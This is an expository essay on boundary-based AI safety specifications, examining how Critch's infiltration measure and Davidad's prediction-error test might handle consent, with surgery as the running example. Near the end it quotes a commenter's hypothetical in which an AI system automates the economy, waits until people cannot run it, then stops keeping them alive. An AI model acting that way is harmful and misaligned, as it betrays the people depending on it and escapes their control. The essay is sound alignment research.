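# Consent and wanted effects in boundary-based AI safety specifications

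## What a boundary specification is and why it needs consent

A boundary specification is a rule, precise enough for a machine to check, that is meant to make an AI system safe by forbidding it to break through the boundaries between people and the world around them. These boundaries include a person's skin and the senses and judgment through which they take in information. A small group of AI safety researchers developed the idea from 2022 onwards, looking for something much simpler than "do what humans value".

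Surgery is the standard example of why a boundary specification needs to account for consent. A patient agrees to let a surgeon cut out a cancerous tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries stops the blade before it punctures the skin. David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad and is the best-known advocate of such specifications, described this case in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written exchange with Chris Lakin. He argued that the patient and surgeon could do nothing to prevent the interference unless the rule made some provision for their agreement.

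Almost no one objects to the operation, but people disagree about why it is acceptable. The reason matters because a formal rule based on it will apply to every case, including much less clear ones.

### Boundaries and preferences

The concept comes from *«Boundaries», Part 1* by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), who used "boundary" to mean a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. Critch's examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. Some authors say "membrane" instead. An arbitrary constraint or social norm does not qualify, because where a boundary lies should not depend entirely on the opinion of the system inside it.

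This is the main attraction for AI safety. A specification built on preferences has to work out what people want, while advocates of boundaries hope that theirs only has to locate something that already exists. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Lakin gives the example of a bacterium, whose boundary can be respected by leaving its membrane intact, without a theory of what the bacterium would like. In a January 2023 comment that Lakin reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Davidad similarly called the defence of boundaries far less ambitious and idiosyncratic than "human values".

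Consent fits awkwardly into this approach because whether someone has agreed to an operation is a fact about their mind and conduct, which is much closer to a preference than to a membrane. An exception for consent therefore brings back some of what the approach set out to avoid. One commenter on Lakin's bacterium post went further, arguing that if a designer draws the boundary widely enough to catch every harm, for instance around the person's entire state, other people will cross it constantly. The framework will then reduce to a theory of "implied consent", and the membrane will contribute nothing. Boundaries that wide do seem hopeless, but the objection has less force against a narrow boundary such as the skin, because most of daily life never crosses it and consent has to settle only the remaining cases.

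### Why its advocates want a minimal rule

The approach rests on a conjecture that Davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), named the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). According to the hypothesis, people can write an understandable list of things that must not happen, such that an AI system that avoids all of them will very probably leave humanity alive, and avoiding all of them is achievable. In the technical version, the list consists of features of possible futures within a formal model of the world, and each feature has a score. Scores near zero across the whole list should imply a high probability of existential safety, and technology within scientific reach should be able to achieve them. Davidad expected boundaries to supply the features. He has since marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated,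 but the hypothesis still explains why the proposed rule is so minimal.

Davidad wanted a minimal specification partly because he was looking for a way through the period of acute danger from AI, and thought a full account of human good could wait. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation that Davidad proofread, passed on an analogy: someone who understands nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. They reported that Davidad was optimistic about rules that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until a better solution turned up, but warned that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Lakin made the same point in *Safety First* (2024), arguing that a minimal rule prevents disaster now and leaves people free to work on the harder problem of getting what they want.

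The other reason is distrust of informal judgment. When asked why he wanted a formal specification, Davidad answered that the ways humans evaluate outcomes are buggy and inconsistent, across people and even within one person, and that laws have done much good by drawing bright lines around definitely bad things. People can also check a short list of prohibitions more easily than a model of everything they care about. The list does not have to be the whole specification, and Davidad accepted that clean water and clean air, for example, would need separate clauses.

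A commenter on *Safety First* doubted that the minimal rule saves much. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what makes people happy, so anyone with enough control over an AI system to stop it killing everyone could presumably also tell it to do nothing that its language model expects people to dislike, at least not without checking first. This is appealing for surgery, since a system that can read the consent form and talk to the patient may not need a theory of boundaries. But the patient's safety then depends on the model's judgment, which is the kind of thing Davidad wanted a bright line to replace. The commenter granted that such judgment would probably not be enough on its own if a powerful system optimised hard against it.

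The minimal rule has its own drawback, which its proponents conceded early. Kolly and Segerie quoted Davidad as saying that the planned system could probably not be used to make sure people don't die of cancer. Cancer occurs inside the boundary, so treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary. The system would work against violence and pandemics because they come from outside.

That concession is easy to confuse with the surgeon example, which came a year later and describes a much worse problem. If an AI system only has to avoid crossing people's boundaries itself, leaving out consent forfeits help the system could have given, possibly a great deal of it, but oncologists can still treat their patients. If the system has to defend everyone's boundaries against everyone else, leaving out consent makes it block treatment that patients have today. Davidad's writings contain both kinds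 of rule. In a footnote to the 2022 draft, he writes that for an initial period only the effects of the AI system's own actions would count towards the scores, which suggests that other people's actions would count afterwards. In the January 2023 comment, he names as his favourite goal to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings".

### Crossing, consent and benefit

The strictest definition of a boundary violation doesn't take consent into account. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines a violation as infiltration, meaning influence that gets inside a person without passing through the boundary's proper channels. Under this definition, a surgeon's scalpel violates the patient's boundary whether or not the patient consented to the operation.

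Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), which defines boundaries mathematically, distinguishes violating a boundary from merely passing through it. Two single-celled organisms may open up to each other to exchange DNA. Something passes through each boundary, but neither is violated if each organism opened up through its own decision process. So a crossing is any effect that passes through a boundary, wanted or not, and a violation is a crossing that the specification forbids. An operation the patient asked for is a welcome crossing. The first post in the series gives the example of an employee who wants to hug the boss in a culture with a norm against touching people without their consent. The employee has to ask first, and asking is a boundary protocol, a procedure that makes the crossing acceptable.

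We can therefore ask three separate questions about an effect: whether it crosses the person's boundary, whether the person consented to it, and whether it is good for them. Four ordinary cases each give a different combination of answers.

| Effect | Does it cross? | Did the person consent? | Is it good for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery to remove a tumour, at the patient's request | Yes | Yes | Usually |
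| Spoken advice that nobody asked for | No | No | Depends on the advice |
| Delivery of a parcel the resident ordered | The fence, yes; the skin, no | Yes, by ordering it | Depends on the contents |
| An injection the person has refused | Yes | No | Possibly |

Advice doesn't cross a listener's boundary, because it comes in through the ears and the listener decides what to make of it. Davidad's own test for piercing a boundary also permits ordinary speech. Terrible advice can still cost someone their savings, so an action that crosses no boundary can have a bad result. Whether delivering the parcel crosses a boundary depends on which boundary is meant. The courier never touches the resident but does walk through the yard gate, and Critch lists a fenced yard as a boundary.

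The injection shows the difference between consent and benefit most clearly. It might contain a vaccine that would spare the person a serious illness, and giving it by force would still wrong them. Surgery can show the reverse, when a patient chooses an operation knowing the risks and ends up worse off, but still consented to it. In the exchange with Lakin, Davidad said he ultimately aimed to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He borrowed this scheme from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. The protector that stops the scalpel applies a crude version of the injunction against harm and thereby breaks the one against disrespecting autonomy.

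It can also be unclear what counts as crossing a boundary. A commenter on the same exchange asked how much of a toxin one person may feed another before it counts as a violation, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide and many people serve a little alcohol. Setting a threshold might resolve that. The commenter also asked whether euthanasia always violates the bodily boundary if that boundary is defined by the continuation of life. Locating the boundary more carefully won't answer this second question, because the answer depends on how much a person's consent can permit.

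### What makes consent valid

A signature or a spoken "yes" is evidence of consent, but sometimes poor evidence. In *Part 3a*, Critch pointed to the Belmont Report, a US national commission's 1979 statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a model of how a highly intelligent non-human institution (in this case, science) should treat human beings. The report's conditions for consent are information, comprehension and voluntariness, and medical ethics and law use nearly the same list.

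The patient must have capacity, meaning the ability to understand and weigh this particular decision and communicate a choice. Someone may have the capacity to consent to a blood test but not to a risky operation. The patient must also have adequate information about what the surgeon will do, the serious risks, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Finally, the choice must be voluntary, which means it wasn't produced by coercion or deception.

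Valid consent also has a scope, covering certain actions by certain people, for certain purposes, over a certain period. A patient who agrees to have a tumour removed has not agreed to lose a healthy kidney in the same operation, even if the kidney would help someone else. Patients also have the right to withdraw consent, but they cannot exercise it under anaesthetic, so the agreed scope is their main protection during the operation.

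An instrument that measured only whether something had passed through the skin would not detect any of this. Davidad acknowledged the gap. He thought a full theory of boundary protocols would be strictly better than what he had, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

The programme Davidad was then running, Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since moved to other work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that the programme would concentrate on a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. ARIA (2026) then announced that he had handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years. Ammann's new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets the goal of specifications that come close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection". This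 is a standard for a public's agreement to a rule, and it does not specify how one patient's agreement lifts the rule for one operation.

There are five main views on how a boundary specification might distinguish wanted effects from violations. Critch holds that a crossing is not a violation when it comes about through the person's own working decision process. Another view, which follows from Davidad's test, is that many wanted effects need no consent because they reach the person through ordinary channels without crossing the boundary. Many moral philosophers and lawyers treat consent as a permission, as when a patient releases a surgeon from a duty not to cut. Others look to what the person would agree to under suitable conditions, which might cover an unconscious patient. The last view is that even valid consent does not excuse every crossing, so a specification needs a further test.

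## Consent as the person's own decision process

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. On Critch's view, this can happen without a violation because each one's own decision process opens its membrane. If Alex had disabled whatever controls Bailey's membrane, the same transfer of DNA into Bailey would have been a violation.

In Critch's example of the employee and the boss, asking first works in much the same way. The boss hears the request and can decide whether to accept the hug before any physical contact.

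Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, extends this to an electrician doing repairs in someone's home. By default, the resident stands between the electrician and the house. The resident opens that boundary for the repairs, and the electrician may then affect the resident's life only through them. Sneaking in to unplug a heater would be a violation even if it prevented an electrical fault. Hacking the broken thermostat to send messages from the resident's email account would also be a violation, even though the electrician touched only electrical equipment. An electrician who overhears a phone call about a television series and makes a joke has technically strayed outside the job, but nobody should mind. On this view, a person opens a boundary for a particular purpose, and small oversteps are tolerated.

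### Why put consent in the decision process?

Critch's definition of a living system already includes a decision process. This is a good reply to the concern that consent, as a fact about someone's mind, is an awkward addition to a boundary specification. He defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that roughly separates its inside from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence inwards and others carry it outwards, and the boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep this arrangement going. Anyone who has located a living system in this sense has therefore located something that makes decisions, and can ask what it decided.

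Preferences may still play a part in the decision process. For example, one of the illustrative decision procedures in *Part 3a* chooses actions that roughly maximise expected utility. But a specification could refer to the process's output, such as an open membrane or a spoken "yes", without assessing the preferences behind it.

Critch also thinks that different parties could agree on boundaries more easily than on most values, because information and causation mean roughly the same thing to everyone. He conjectures that even fairly arbitrary colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting each other's boundaries. He calls this speculation and doesn't prove it, though he thinks there is a theorem to be found. If he is right, an AI system with unfamiliar values might still see asking before crossing a boundary as a sensible way to deal with others.

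The account also applies when people act on an AI system. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. In Critch's terms, a corrigible system opens its own boundary so that people can change it or shut it down. It must also largely avoid interfering with people's thinking about whether to correct it.

### Measuring what gets in

To turn this into mathematics, *Part 3a* divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts:

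- V, the inside (Critch says "viscera"), which for a person includes organs, thoughts and memories
- A, the person's actions, such as speech and movement
- P, the person's perceptions, meaning what the eyes, ears and skin register
- E, the environment, which is everything else, including the surgeon

If the boundary is intact, the environment affects the inside only through perceptions. Infiltration measures how far this fails, using conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory.

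Mutual information is the amount by which learning one fact reduces your uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Conditional mutual information is the reduction that remains when you already know some third fact. If you have no idea whether it is raining, a visitor's wet umbrella tells you a lot. If you have already looked out of the window, it tells you nothing more, so the conditional mutual information is zero. In symbols,

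I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z),

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Critch's definition is then

Infil = Agg over t of I((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}); E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t).

Suppose an observer knows everything about a person's current inside, actions and perceptions, and wants to predict the person's inside and actions a moment later. Infiltration is how much the prediction improves if the observer can also look at the environment. It is zero when looking at the environment adds nothing, which means that everything about to affect the person was already inside them or in their perceptions. Exfiltration is the matching quantity for influence that leaves a person without going through their actions.

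"Agg" stands for a way of combining the scores from all the moments, and Critch leaves open whether to use an average, a discounted average or the maximum. The choice matters a great deal for surgery. If one bit of infiltration occurs in a single step out of a thousand, the average is 0.001 bits, but the maximum is 1 bit. Averaging over a lifetime reduces the score for a two-hour operation to almost zero, and it does the same for a stabbing.

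### An operation in one step

A toy case, not taken from Critch, shows what the formula can detect. A patient is under anaesthetic, so P does not register the blade. The environment either contains a cut at this moment or doesn't, and a moment later the patient's tissue is cut or intact accordingly. The patient's inside includes a memory of having agreed to or refused the operation. Half of all patients agree, and nothing else varies.

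| How the cut comes about | Infiltration | Does the cut follow the patient's agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon flips a fair coin | 1 bit | No |
| The surgeon cuts exactly those who remember agreeing | 0 | Yes |
| The surgeon always cuts | 0 | No |
| The surgeon cuts exactly those who remember refusing | 0 | No, the reverse |
| The surgeon follows a signed form, but the patient has forgotten signing or refusing | 1 bit | Yes |
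| An experimenter sets the cut at random, for patients who agreed | 1 bit | No |
| An experimenter sets the cut at random, for patients who refused | 1 bit | No |

If the surgeon decides by coin flip, knowing everything about the patient doesn't help the observer predict the cut. Looking at the surgeon reveals the outcome, which gives a score of exactly one bit. If the surgeon follows the patient's remembered agreement, the observer can predict the cut from that memory alone, so the score is zero. So far, the formula seems to identify consent.

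The infiltration formula measures whether the patient's present state predicts the cut, not whether the patient consented. If a surgeon always cuts, the observer can predict every cut, so infiltration is zero even though half the patients refused. A surgeon who operates only on people who said no also scores zero, because a remembered refusal predicts the cut just as well as a remembered agreement. If the anaesthetic has erased the patient's memory of the answer, a surgeon who faithfully follows the signed form scores a full bit, because only the form now records the answer.

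A measure based on correlation misses a surgeon who always cuts, because an influence that never varies carries no information. Measuring causation instead fixes this. An experimenter could override the surgeon, set the cut at random, and see whether the patient's tissue changes. This detects boundary crossings well, but randomising also breaks any link between the cut and the patient's answer, so cuts score one bit whether the patient agreed or refused.

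A cleverer measure of the same kind would not do better. Patients sometimes enrol in surgical trials in which chance decides who has the operation. Their incisions would score one bit on either version, though their consent to the arrangement may be as good as anyone's.

### What the decision rule has to add

If infiltration only finds crossings, the decision rule has to sort the acceptable ones from the violations. In *Part 3a* a decision rule is any function

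r: V × A × P → Δ(V × A),

which takes the person's current inside, actions and perceptions and returns probabilities for their next inside and actions. The rule ignores E. What really happens to the person may depend on E as well, and Critch calls the mismatch between the rule and reality its description error. The error is zero only when the rule matches reality exactly, from which it follows that a perfectly accurate rule requires zero infiltration.

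That result is in tension with the paramecia example. While they exchange DNA, what Bailey contains next depends on what Alex is sending, so no rule that ignores the environment can predict it perfectly. If acting "in accordance with" Bailey's decision rule meant that the rule stayed perfectly accurate throughout, the exchange would be a violation after all. Counting the newly opened pore as part of Bailey's perceptions would let the DNA enter through a permitted channel, but the hole made by a knife could then count as a perception too, unless we already know who decided to make it.

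The more sensible reading is that Bailey's rule was working normally until the opening and produced it. This also means we can't simply use whichever rule best describes what happened. With the surgeon who always cuts, the rule that anaesthetised patients acquire incisions fits perfectly. Critch warns that description error measures how well a rule predicts a system, not how well the system decides. To assess consent, we have to know how the patient decides when awake and left alone, and whether a decision of that kind led to the cut.

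This reading gives the right answer in most of the toy cases. The patient who forgot signing still consented, because her decision process produced the signature, while the patients who refused did not consent. The coin flip is acceptable only if the patient agreed to a coin flip. The surgeon who always cuts is harder to judge when the patient happens to have agreed. Critch's wording requires only that the other party's decision rule keep operating and lead to the opening, and this patient's did. A stricter condition would require that a refusal would have prevented the surgery. The stricter condition seems better for an AI system, because a system that ignores refusals is dangerous even when nobody refuses.

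None of this appears in the formula, which covers only the next step. Asking permission takes several steps: the asker speaks, the listener perceives the words, thinks and replies, and the asker responds. A commenter on *Part 3a* tried to draw two communicating systems in Critch's notation and found that a reply could either run through the listener's inside or go straight from perception to action.

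The second route is a problem for consent, because a decision rule in Critch's sense covers everything a person's body and mind do next, including heartbeats and reflexes. A half-sedated patient who grunts when asked a question has produced an output of the rule. Someone has to specify which outputs count as decisions, and the obvious criteria are the medical ones of capacity, information and voluntariness. I think the view can accept these criteria, but then much of the definition of consent lies outside the mathematics.

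Some crossings also change the decision rule. A paramecium leaves the exchange with different DNA, and a patient may leave a course of psychiatric treatment with different priorities. It seems natural to judge the crossing by the earlier rule, since otherwise anyone could justify an intrusion by making the victim glad of it. Critch calls letting someone else change your preferences a profound vulnerability and a kind of boundary opening. He points out that Bayes' theorem describes how beliefs should change, but it is unclear where rules for changing preferences could come from, other than our existing preferences. He hopes embryology can help, because neighbouring cells build a body together by opening channels between them called gap junctions. An abstract account of when those channels open and close might also show when people should let others influence them, but nobody in this debate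 has worked one out.

### Viruses and nutrients

Viral infection is the hardest test for this view. Many viruses attach to receptors on a cell's surface instead of breaking through its membrane, and the cell takes them in using some of the same machinery it uses for nutrients. If a crossing is acceptable whenever the cell's own process lets it happen, infection is as acceptable as feeding. Distinguishing the two by what the cell wants would appeal to preferences, and Critch's stated aim is to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.

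His definition suggests another reply. In a living system, the decision process has to keep the system going, including the boundary and the process itself. *Part 3a* says that a decision rule fits well over some period if its total description error is small, which requires that infiltration stay low and that the system's own choices not make the rule inaccurate later. Nutrients let a cell keep following its rule. If a virus takes over the cell's machinery to copy itself, the cell stops following that rule, which soon predicts its behaviour badly. If the cell bursts, there is no boundary left to describe. We can say all this without mentioning what the cell wants.

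Self-preservation explains reasonably well what is wrong with infection, but it is a poor account of consent because it is closer to a test of benefit. Nothing distinguishes a virus from a nutrient at the moment of entry, so a specification would have to forecast the consequences of each crossing. Some viruses also lie dormant for years and barely disturb the cell. More importantly, the test gives the wrong results for people. Forcibly injecting someone with a vaccine they had refused would pass, because the vaccine helps their body and mind carry on as before, while an operation that a well-informed patient chose would fail if it killed them.

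One could say instead that the virus gets in by deception. Its outer proteins fit a receptor that serves some other purpose, so the cell's process runs normally but on a misleading cue. This seems more promising to me because it resembles the usual reason a lie spoils consent. However, we can only call the cue misleading if we know what the receptor is for. A biologist could answer that from the cell's evolutionary history, which is at least more objective than guessing at the cell's wishes. For a person, the equivalent is what they thought they were agreeing to, and infiltration does not measure that. An infiltration measure would therefore also allow an AI system to obtain agreement by persuasion alone.

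### Disputes about the formalism

The most detailed criticism came from Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher who had earlier devised Cartesian frames, another way of modelling an agent and its environment. In the comments on *Part 3a*, he called the post his favourite thing he had read on the forum LessWrong in the past year, then listed what he would change.

Garrabrant doubted that a boundary divides neatly into actions and perceptions. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing out of the inside, and the perceptive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing in from the environment, and letting the two overlap. Critch replied that one could break the boundary into very many small features and use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit, to assign each feature to the inside or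 the environment, whichever controls it more. Garrabrant accepted that the post already defined the two parts along these lines, but he still found a clean split unrealistic, since some features might be under the control of both sides or neither. He added that by calling the model "wrong" he meant only that he wished it were slightly different.

Garrabrant's overlap seems better for consent. Suppose a patient with a tremor signs a form while a nurse holds their hand. If the Shapley calculation assigns the patient 60 per cent of the control, the signature counts as the patient's action, and at 40 per cent it counts as something that happened to them. But a nurse who steadies the pen and a nurse who pushes it could have similar shares. Sorting every feature into one of these two categories discards information about whether the signature expresses the patient's decision, which is what matters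 for consent.

He also objected to the model's use of a single timeline to describe how a system changes. Davidad agreed in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, where he called the model's universal ticking clock clearly inadequate and said he preferred an ordering in which some events causally precede others. He thought Garrabrant's approach to time was better still, though it would make boundaries even harder to define. This matters for the patient who forgot signing, because the formula depends only on the patient's present state. Last week's agreement therefore counts only if some trace of it remains in that state.

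*Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy* (2026), a LessWrong essay, praises boundaries as a concept but worries that Critch "overformalized" it, making an approximate idea look misleadingly precise. The criticism is partly right, because an infiltration score, however precise, would not reveal whether a patient had agreed. But the formula is what exposed this problem. A looser statement of the idea would have hidden the fact that a surgeon who cuts only people who refuse gets a perfect score.

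### The missing mathematics of boundary protocols

Critch's view most needs a formal definition of a boundary protocol, and nobody in this debate seems to have produced one. Lakin (2023), in *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, listed as an open question how to formally define such a protocol, meaning which conditions permit exceptions to the default ban on violations. In a February 2024 exchange, Davidad admitted that he couldn't fill in the details and hoped that Critch, perhaps with help from the workshop's participants, would write down how to start.

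Work since then has mostly concerned the boundaries themselves. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), by a participant in a second workshop in April 2024, proposes a branch of mathematics called double categorical systems theory as a natural language for describing them. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) uses nearly the same four-way division as Critch, but applies it to whole processes over a period of time and does not require that a system's future depend only on its present. This could help with the forgetful patient, because if the observer may also consult the patient's past actions, including the signature, the cut becomes predictable again and its score falls to zero. Unfortunately, the score also falls to zero for a surgeon who consults the form and cuts only those who declined to sign.

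In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) wrote a program that takes unlabelled measurements from a simulated world and groups the variables that share the most information. It then tests whether each group has an approximate boundary, allowing a small amount of leakage because every real boundary leaks. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. When simulated agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into a single agent. It also tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke adapted the simulated agents to avoid rare changes.

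Both results are discouraging for inferring consent from data. A surgeon and a patient interact closely, and a patient may sign a consent form only once in ten years. Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. The method also aims only to find boundaries and does not define permission to cross them.

The closest parallel to a boundary protocol is the "delegation envelope", from research on delegating tasks to AI agents. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines it as the set of actions that satisfy four conditions, concerning meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional authority. The agent may act freely inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must escalate or do nothing outside it. In a version for uncertain cases, more serious actions require more confidence that all four conditions hold. A surgical robot built this way would remove the agreed tumour,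 ask about doubtful tissue next to it and leave the kidney alone.

This definition is much more usable than an infiltration score, and its form suits a protocol. But the conditions come from contracts that the envelope takes as given. Someone must already have authorised the operation. Critch's account would require that authorisation to be connected to the patient's own decision process, and the definition does not connect them.

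## Wanted effects that reach a person through ordinary channels

Much of the help people give each other needs no authorisation, as when a friend recommends a restaurant or a colleague leaves fruit in the office kitchen. On Davidad's account, effects like these don't "pierce" (cross) a boundary, so the question of consent never comes up. On this view, a theory of consent has far fewer cases to deal with, though it still has to deal with surgery.

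He set out the test behind this view by late January 2024, in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*.

### The prediction-error test

A boundary, in Davidad's sense, is a division within a causal model of a person, not a region of physical space. The causal model summarises a much more detailed physical model of the world, and in it the outside world affects the person's inside only through perception. An action crosses the boundary if it makes this model predict worse relative to the best model that has the same variables but lets the outside world influence the inside directly.

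The simplified model has to be compared with a rival because people are hard to predict even when nothing crosses their boundaries. Suppose a woman gets a phone call with bad news and cries. Both models include the news reaching her through her ears, so the rival predicts her reaction no better, and the call doesn't cross her boundary. Now suppose someone slips a tasteless sedative into her drink. The simplified model uses only what she perceives, so it predicts an ordinary evening. The rival can include a direct link from the drug to her brain, so it predicts that she will fall asleep.

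The test also compares the world in which the action happens with the world in which it doesn't. If S is the simplified model's error and R is the rival's, an action a crosses the boundary when

S(a) − R(a) > S(no action) − R(no action).

Davidad gave the test in words and did not say how to measure error. A common choice charges a model log₂(1/p) bits when something happens to which it gave probability p. With that choice, a short calculation (not Davidad's) connects his test to Critch's formula. For a single step, and a rival that predicts as well as possible, the gap splits exactly into two parts:

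S − R = infiltration + departure from the ordinary.

The departure term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It compares what happens to people in a given state with what the simplified model, fitted to ordinary life, predicts.

This helps with the surgeon who always cuts and whose infiltration score is zero. If the simplified model gives an incision a 1 in 1,024 chance at any moment, its loss on each cut is 10 bits. The rival model can take the surgeon into account, so its loss is zero. All 10 bits come from the departure term, so Davidad's test detects a crossing that Critch's formula misses. But the simplified model's loss is 10 bits whether or not the patient agreed to the cut.

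### Davidad's verdicts

Davidad was answering seven questions from another commenter.

| Case | Does it cross the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Speaking, which distracts the listener | Probably not |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources without touching them | Almost surely not |
| Keeping a cure from someone who is dying | Definitely not |
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
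| Giving someone free food that they would have bought anyway | Probably not |
| Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of an advert they just saw | Definitely not |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe |

Speech doesn't cross a person's boundary because it reaches them through the usual flow of information through the senses. Davidad sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch here. A noise that damages the ear does cross the boundary, because a burst eardrum isn't well described as a change in someone's mental state. Some "superstimuli", meaning signals outside the conditions under which the simplified model works, also cross it.

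Free food is allowed if it is of a normal kind and the person has the usual control over whether to accept it. The requirement of control partly substitutes for consent, since the gift is unobjectionable partly because the recipient can leave it on the doorstep. But checking whether someone can refuse a gift is much easier than checking whether they have agreed to it.

The concrete crosses the boundary even though it never touches anyone. The simplified model predicts that people can walk to a nearby street, as they normally can, and that prediction fails once the house is sealed.

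The same reasoning seems to cover food, since people can normally get themselves a meal and destroying every source of food takes that ability away. Davidad didn't explain why he treats food differently, and said only that the food case shows why a specification needs more than boundaries. Perhaps his simplified model includes where people can go but not what they can obtain.

Withholding the cure passes Davidad's test because failing to help has no counterfactual impact. Another commenter asked whether he was sure of this even when the disease is about to violate the patient's boundary. His test still seems to allow withholding the cure, because the disease would have got in anyway if the person with the cure had never existed. But a system whose job is to defend people's boundaries would have to act, at least against an infection.

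As for the bad trade, Davidad held that exploiting someone's habits is not a violation if nobody has corrupted those habits. The advert crosses the boundary unless it works in the way people typically influence one another. He admitted that existing advertising is "pretty bad" and called this a weak point of the whole concept. Two companies could also split the work, with one showing a familiar kind of advert and the other offering the bad trade, and neither would cross a boundary.

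### The case for the view

This approach is practical because an AI system needs no record of consent for most of what it does. It can answer a question or offer someone lunch without working out whether their silence meant yes. The approach also answers fairly well the worry that a widely drawn boundary would make all of daily life depend on implied consent. Davidad's boundary extends well beyond the skin, but he defines it by a model of ordinary life, so ordinary life mostly doesn't cross it.

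The test also suits his plan for using it. As Kolly and Segerie described the plan, developers would train an AI system inside a detailed simulation of the world and prove there that its behaviour satisfied the specification. In principle, they could use the simulation to calculate the prediction errors for a proposed action before anyone carried it out.

The test also permits unwanted effects that arrive through the same channels as wanted ones. In Critch's example, an employee has to ask before hugging the boss. But if touch is treated like sound, an uninvited hug doesn't cross the boundary any more than a welcome one does, and neither does a much more intimate touch that causes no injury. The law, by contrast, distinguishes everyday contact from other touching.

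### Familiar harms and new treatments

What counts as ordinary depends on the data behind the simplified model. If those data include casinos, a slot machine designed to keep people playing until their money runs out is an ordinary influence, so it passes. A hypothetical film that cures severe depression in an afternoon, by affecting viewers more strongly than any conversation could, is an unprecedented superstimulus, so it fails no matter how much a patient wants to watch it.

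A familiar kind of influence can still cross the boundary. A stabbing does so even in a city where stabbings are common, because the blade reaches the victim's organs without going through perception, and the infiltration part of the gap measures this. The objection is strongest for influences that come through the senses, where the gap depends almost entirely on the departure term.

Designers could update the model as life changes. The film would then pass once enough people had seen it, though the rule would have to make an exception for the earliest viewers. Updating would also let harmful practices pass if they were introduced gradually. If adverts become slightly more manipulative each year, and designers refit the model each year, no advert is ever far from the ordinary. Freezing the model at some date would prevent this but would forbid any later treatment that works in a new way.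 The prediction-error test does not take consent into account, so it would forbid such a treatment even for patients who agreed to it.

### People who are already walled in

Davidad himself pointed out an awkward consequence of the concrete case. If someone is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete adds no prediction error, so it doesn't count as crossing the boundary.

This is sometimes less bad than it sounds. If rescuers would have broken through on Friday, a second layer of concrete keeps the prisoner inside longer, and a prediction that runs to the weekend will show the difference. But if nobody was going to rescue the prisoner, the test gives no protection against further walls. A similar problem arises when two machines seal a house at the same time and either alone would have been enough. Each machine's concrete makes no difference given the other's, so by this test neither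 machine has crossed the boundary.

One solution is to score the person's condition instead of the change caused by a particular action. Davidad suggested something like this in tweets from August 2022, which Lakin (2023) collected in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*. He proposed a "night watchman", an extremely powerful AI system that would guarantee everyone a baseline of security and do nothing else. Each citizen's score would fall as their boundaries were violated or they fell short of baseline access to natural resources, and the night watchman's score would be the lowest of these. A prisoner would lower the score no matter who imprisoned them, so the night watchman would have a reason to free them.

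Taking the minimum, however, gives the system no reason to protect someone from a harm that would still leave them better off than the worst-off person. If the prisoner is at −5 and a neighbour is at 0, the night watchman's score is −5, and partly walling in the neighbour, so that they fall to −4, doesn't change it. Adding up everyone's scores would fix this, but the system could then violate one person's boundary to spare several others. In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Lakin considered minimising net violations and disliked how close it came to utilitarianism.

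### Constructive goals and psychological harm

Davidad addresses the problem of destroyed food by adding a few constructive goals to the prohibitions, including sustenance and clean water and air. The night watchman's score already included natural resources in 2022, so this was not a fix added late.

Constructive goals would also help with a scenario that another commenter on the compilation put to Lakin. In it, an AI system automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining the machinery that keeps them alive. Lakin suggested that if the system had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. A goal of keeping people supplied would apply even if the system had never promised anything. The prediction-error test probably doesn't help, because on Davidad's view even deliberately destroying people's food doesn't cross their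 boundaries.

A system with the goal of keeping everyone fed would have a reason to force-feed a hunger striker. Davidad's 2022 wording, "baseline access", is better because a hunger striker who refuses a meal still has access to food.

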